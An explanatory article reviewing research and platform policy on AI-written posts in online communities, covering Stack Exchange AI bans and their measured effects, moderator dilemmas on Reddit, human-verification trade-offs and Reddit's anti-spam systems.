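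Seven moderators said that AI posts became less common after they introduced rules. Nobody checked this independently, and the moderators could not have counted AI posts that they failed to recognise. But a rule can work without reliable detection if some members used AI only because they did not know that the community objected. It will have less effect on spammers, since bots don't read rules, as a moderator of r/explainlikeimfive pointed out.

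Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities and moderates r/AskHistorians, gives a more recent account in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). Her team has long removed short or careless answers because Reddit's voting favours whatever appears first, and a good historical answer takes time to write. AI makes this problem worse because it can produce a thorough-looking answer within minutes. The moderators used to judge whether a writer knew the subject, and now they must also judge whether the writer is human.

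Gilbert says that members increasingly accuse each other of using AI, and that the accused are often real experts, once including a famous historian. Many others have disabilities or learned English as a second language, especially in former Commonwealth countries. The team deletes public accusations but has also wrongly banned people. It has an appeals process, but Gilbert has seen people withdraw after a false accusation, so a community that bans AI to protect its human experts can lose some of them.

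Gilbert partly credits volunteer moderators for AI text being rarer on Reddit than on LinkedIn. They probably deserve some credit, but LinkedIn members also have more reason to use AI.

Volunteers can enforce a ban only if the site's owner lets them. In 2023, the company that runs Stack Exchange told moderators to stop deleting posts or suspending people on the basis of AI detectors. One moderator replied that the Stack Overflow team had recognised within two weeks that detectors were unreliable. The moderator also said that the company's private instructions prevented moderators from removing almost any post for being AI-written. Moderators across the network went on strike that June. Community Data Science's *AI Didn’t Start the Fire* connects the strike to older tensions between the company and its volunteers.

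### Eighteen forums that banned AI answers

Before the strike, only some of Stack Exchange's nearly 180 forums had banned AI-generated content. Ma, He and colleagues (2026) used this variation as a natural experiment in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*. They identified 18 forums that had announced a ban by April 2023 and studied weekly activity from 30 November 2022, the day of ChatGPT's release, to 8 April 2023. Moderators enforced the bans using detectors and their own judgement, and could suspend people who broke the rule.

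The researchers matched forums on eight characteristics, including age, number of questions, answers per question, votes and subject area. This left 15 forums with a ban and 85 without one. They used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups changed.

The bans reduced AI text. A detector rated 3.6% of about 230,000 answers as at least 90% likely to be AI-generated. Before the bans, the share of such answers was similar in forums that later had bans and those that did not. Afterwards, it fell sharply in the forums with bans and rose slightly in the others.

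Ma and colleagues measured how well each forum handled questions by the share that received an accepted answer within eight hours, the average time accepted answers take to appear. On Stack Exchange, the person who asks a question can mark one answer as accepted. The table shows the researchers' estimates, converted into changes from the level they would expect without a ban.

| Outcome | All forums | Science and technology | Other subjects |
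|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per week | +14% | +6%, could be chance | +25% |
| Answers per question | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Questions with an accepted answer within eight hours | 16.7% to 13.4% | 14.4% to 13.7%, could be chance | 19.5% to 12.8% |

The paper reports a 13% overall rise in questions, but that figure is on a logarithmic scale and has not been converted to a percentage. It also reports a 3.3% fall in quickly accepted answers, but the fall was 3.3 percentage points. About a fifth of the questions that would have had an accepted answer within eight hours no longer did. In the forums on other subjects, such as language, culture and the arts, the share was about a third.

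These forums are small, so a large percentage can mean a few posts. A typical forum on other subjects would have received about nine questions a week without a ban, but received about eleven with one. Multiplying these numbers by the shares in the table gives about 1.7 questions a week with a quickly accepted answer before the change and 1.4 after it. The bans seem to have led more people to ask questions and slightly fewer to accept an answer within eight hours. The calculation is rough because it combines averages from forums of different sizes.

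Quick acceptance can fall without answers getting worse. Someone may have accepted a fluent but wrong AI answer after ten minutes, while a correct human answer that arrived the next morning would count against the ban. Ma and colleagues did not check whether the accepted answers were right.

### How firm the results are

The forums introduced their bans on different dates, so the standard method partly compares late adopters with forums that already had a ban. This comparison can mislead if the effect of a ban grows over time. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only forums that had not yet introduced a ban as the comparison. For all subjects together, neither the rise in questions nor the fall in the share with a quickly accepted answer was then statistically significant. Outside science and technology, questions still rose by about 18%, and that share fell by 11.4 percentage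 points.

The bans may also have had an effect in science and technology that the study was too small to detect. The margin of error for questions there runs from a 9% fall to a 24% rise. Only 15 forums with bans remained after matching, split between the two subject groups. With so few, one unusual forum can affect the result, and the usual margins of error tend to be too narrow.

The period before the bans is also short, typically about five weeks, and ChatGPT had just come out. Ma and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in the weeks just before a ban. They found some differences in the number of questions more than eight weeks before, but consider these too early and too irregular to matter. They also got similar results when they left out forums that had banned AI early, which is reassuring, though the study covers only about four months.

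### Reliability and social contact

Ma and colleagues argue that a ban gives people more reason to visit a forum when its members can offer something a chatbot cannot, such as a more reliable answer or contact with someone who has been in the same situation. A ban can also slow answers down, because members can no longer use AI to write them.

To test the first part of this explanation, the researchers took up to ten questions from each forum, 1,612 in all, and asked ChatGPT to answer them. Two people rated the replies against the accepted human answers. On forums where ChatGPT did worse, the bans raised the number of questions by about 25% and did not clearly change how quickly people accepted answers. On forums where it did better, the number of questions did not clearly rise, but the share with a quickly accepted answer fell by 5.1 percentage points.

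The gain and the loss may therefore have occurred in different forums. A forum where chatbots give poor answers might attract more questions without slowing down much, while one where chatbots give good answers might slow down without attracting anyone.

The evidence about social contact is weaker. The researchers scored forums by how often their questions used words with social meaning. Questions rose by 12% in the more social half and by 15% in the less social half. Only the 12% rise was statistically significant, because the estimate for the less social half was much less precise. A direct comparison found no clear difference between the two halves. The loss of speed seemed larger in the less social forums (6.9 points compared with 1.6), though the evidence for that difference is also borderline.

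Removing AI answers probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown. In the forums on other subjects, questions typically received between one and two answers, so if AI wrote 3.6% of answers, there were about five AI answers per 100 questions. Even if all of these had been accepted within eight hours and nobody had replaced them, the share of questions with an accepted answer in that time would have fallen by about 5 points, not 6.7. The detector may have missed many AI answers, but people's behaviour probably changed as well.

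Ma and colleagues found signs of such a change. After the bans, questions and answers in these forums became longer, more subjective and more concerned with social matters. Experienced members asked and answered a larger share of the questions. A thoughtful reply to a complicated personal question takes longer to write, so some of the delay may come from people using the forums for questions that chatbots answer badly.

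### Why other researchers found fewer questions

Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, also studied Stack Exchange but found that bans reduced the number and quality of questions and answers. The two studies broadly agree that fewer questions were resolved under the bans.

Wang and Zheng think people replaced some of the banned AI answers with human answers that were even worse. Suppose a forum has 90 human answers that average 7 out of 10 and ten AI answers that average 5. Deleting the AI answers should raise the forum's average from 6.8 to 7. If the average falls instead, the new answers must be poor, or the people who used to write good ones must be contributing less. Wang and Zheng also argue that fewer and poorer answers discourage people from asking, particularly those with good questions.

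The two studies may differ partly because of Stack Overflow, by far the largest forum in the network. Ma and colleagues say it dominates the communities in Wang and Zheng's study. Ma and colleagues' own matched sample cannot include it, because the sample's busiest week had about 525 questions and Stack Overflow was receiving about 25,000 a week.

One very large forum can make a network's total number of questions fall even when the average forum grows. Suppose that after a ban, Stack Overflow loses 10% of its weekly questions, or 2,500, while 17 small forums with 50 questions a week each gain 13%, or about 110 between them. The network has lost nearly 2,400 weekly questions, but the average forum has gained about 12%. A site's owner might care more about the total, and the moderators of a small forum about the average.

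The method may also matter. Wang and Zheng used generalised synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened to a forum without a ban from forums that had none, weighted by how the forums moved together beforehand. Stack Overflow introduced its ban within a week of ChatGPT's release, so its earlier data could reflect how it responded to holidays or changes in Google's search results, but not to a chatbot that answers programming questions. If programmers switched to ChatGPT faster than members of other forums did, the method could attribute some of the resulting loss to the ban. Likewise, estimates of ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow may include some effect of the ban.

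*Unraveling the Impact*, by Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan, compares Stack Overflow with the subreddit r/AskProgramming and finds fewer questions, answers and first-time contributors on Stack Overflow after the ban. The comparison has the same difficulty, because Reddit's programming communities lost little activity to ChatGPT, so Stack Overflow would probably have declined relative to r/AskProgramming even without a ban.

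The answers that remained were longer, more complex and more positive, and they received more upvotes. The researchers take the votes as a sign of higher quality, but votes may also have risen because fewer answers were competing for them. The longer answers fit with Ma and colleagues' findings outside science and technology. In an experiment with 440 people, the researchers also found that contributors made more effort to show their knowledge when AI was not allowed. A ban may therefore change how people write, even if it doesn't stop them from leaving.

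A ban did not stop Stack Overflow from later losing nearly all its new questions. The three studies measured only the early effects of bans, so they cannot show whether a ban helped a small forum survive until 2026.

### What platforms do now

Most large platforms have chosen labels and existing rules over bans. Gao and colleagues collected policies from 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025, and just over two-thirds had policies that specifically addressed AI content. Most of these applied their usual rules, such as those on harmful material, to AI content or had a policy on labelling it. Fewer covered who owns AI content or whether people can earn money from it, and those were mainly sites for creative work or sharing knowledge. At the time of the study, China was the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on all AI-generated content in public online spaces.

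Reddit lets each subreddit decide how to handle AI posts but has strengthened its own measures against bots and spam. In March 2026, it began asking accounts it suspects are automated to prove that a person is behind them. In July, it described new AI systems for finding spam, much of which comes from marketers who hope that chatbots will repeat their recommendations. According to Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026), these systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) adds that users now see 20% less spam and that Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day.

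These are the company's own figures, and a count of removed posts does not show how many it missed. *Reddit用AI严打营销垃圾 每日捕获2.5万帖* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that Reddit attributes the rise in spam it catches mainly to better tools, not to much more spam. The new systems look for suspicious signs when someone creates an account and for groups of accounts that covertly promote the same thing. Volunteer moderators still handle more than half of the posts that break the rules.

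In August, Reddit gave more moderators access to an AI-powered tool called Rules Hub and began restricting what people can see without logging in (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*). In October, Csutoras (2026) argued in *At Mod World, Reddit’s CEO Just Gave Brands More Reasons To Build* that the chief executive's plans for deeper communities also give companies more reason to start their own subreddits. That could weaken moderation, one of the main defences against planted posts, because a company that runs a subreddit has a say in who moderates it.

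### What a human check can prove

A human check can only show that a person was present when an account took the test, and that person may paste in AI text a minute later. An automated account may also be useful, such as one that posts match results on a football forum. Bans on AI text and checks for human users therefore deal with different problems, and a community that objects to both AI-written posts and bots needs both.

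Checking only suspicious accounts protects most people's privacy but misses bots that pass for human. Suppose a site has 98,000 people and 2,000 bots, and its software flags 60% of the bots and 1% of the people, so the site checks 1,200 bots and 980 people. If every bot fails and one person in ten leaves rather than take the check, the site removes 1,200 bots and loses 98 people. If it checks everyone, it removes the other 800 bots but loses another 9,702 people.

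How many people would leave depends on the check. Tapping a button on a phone is a minor step, but having to provide a face scan or an identity document could seriously worry someone posting about abuse, illness or an employer. Stricter checks are harder to fake, but they also create records that someone could leak or demand. Reddit's members are used to writing under invented names, and those in its support groups might not write at all without them.

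Some communities have devised their own ways to check that members are human. Lloyd and colleagues mention an older practice of posting a photo of oneself holding a piece of paper with the date on it, which image generators have made much less convincing. The researchers also suggest showing moderators how long someone spent editing a post. This would reveal text that was pasted in quickly, but it would also let moderators watch how members write, and a bot could wait before posting.

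### Members who need AI to write

An outright ban is simple to explain, but it excludes people who need help expressing their own ideas. A moderator of r/AskHistorians gave the example of an expert on German history who writes an answer in German and has ChatGPT translate it. The moderator considered this acceptable because the ideas were the expert's own. Gilbert says that the subreddit's current policy still permits some uses of AI.

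A rule that depends on who came up with the ideas is harder to enforce, because the finished text may look the same either way. The expert could keep the German draft to show moderators, but a dishonest member could have AI write one. Moderators would often have to ask follow-up questions or take people at their word. A ban spares them these judgements only if they can tell when someone has broken it, and they often can't.

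As a compromise, the subreddit r/CryptoCurrency at first let people write part of a post with AI if they disclosed it. Many did not disclose it, quality fell, and members voted for a ban. People can be expected to hide their AI use when readers think less of posts that admit to it.

The researchers who found that AI users on Stack Overflow posted more answers advise against complete bans, according to Alsup. Ma and colleagues suggest labelling simple factual questions as open to AI and complicated or personal ones as for humans only, which would direct people's effort to where it matters most. But someone who is happy with an AI answer can already get one from a chatbot in seconds, so people might not need a forum for the questions open to AI.

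### Selling human conversation

Reddit's income depends partly on people believing that its members are human. Lloyd and colleagues quote its chief executive, who wrote in May 2025 that "Reddit works because it's human". According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), advertising brought in $847 million of the company's $895 million revenue in its latest quarter. Google also pays a reported $60 million a year to use Reddit's posts, or about $15 million a quarter, which is less than 2% of revenue. OpenAI has a content deal with Reddit too, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026).

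This gives Reddit a good reason to remove obvious bots, since advertisers and AI companies would pay less for a site full of them. It has less reason to look for convincing bots, although these may mislead users more. Every extra check may drive away real users who see adverts, while an AI post that nobody recognises can attract replies and views like any other.

It is hard to make manipulation expensive by removing fake votes. Novaknown found upvotes for sale at $0.02 each and estimates that about 40 cents' worth is enough to lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. If Reddit deleted four out of every five bought votes, the same result would cost $2, which is still trivial for a company selling mattresses. Requiring the account that posted the recommendation to prove it is human might not help either, because the marketer could take the test.
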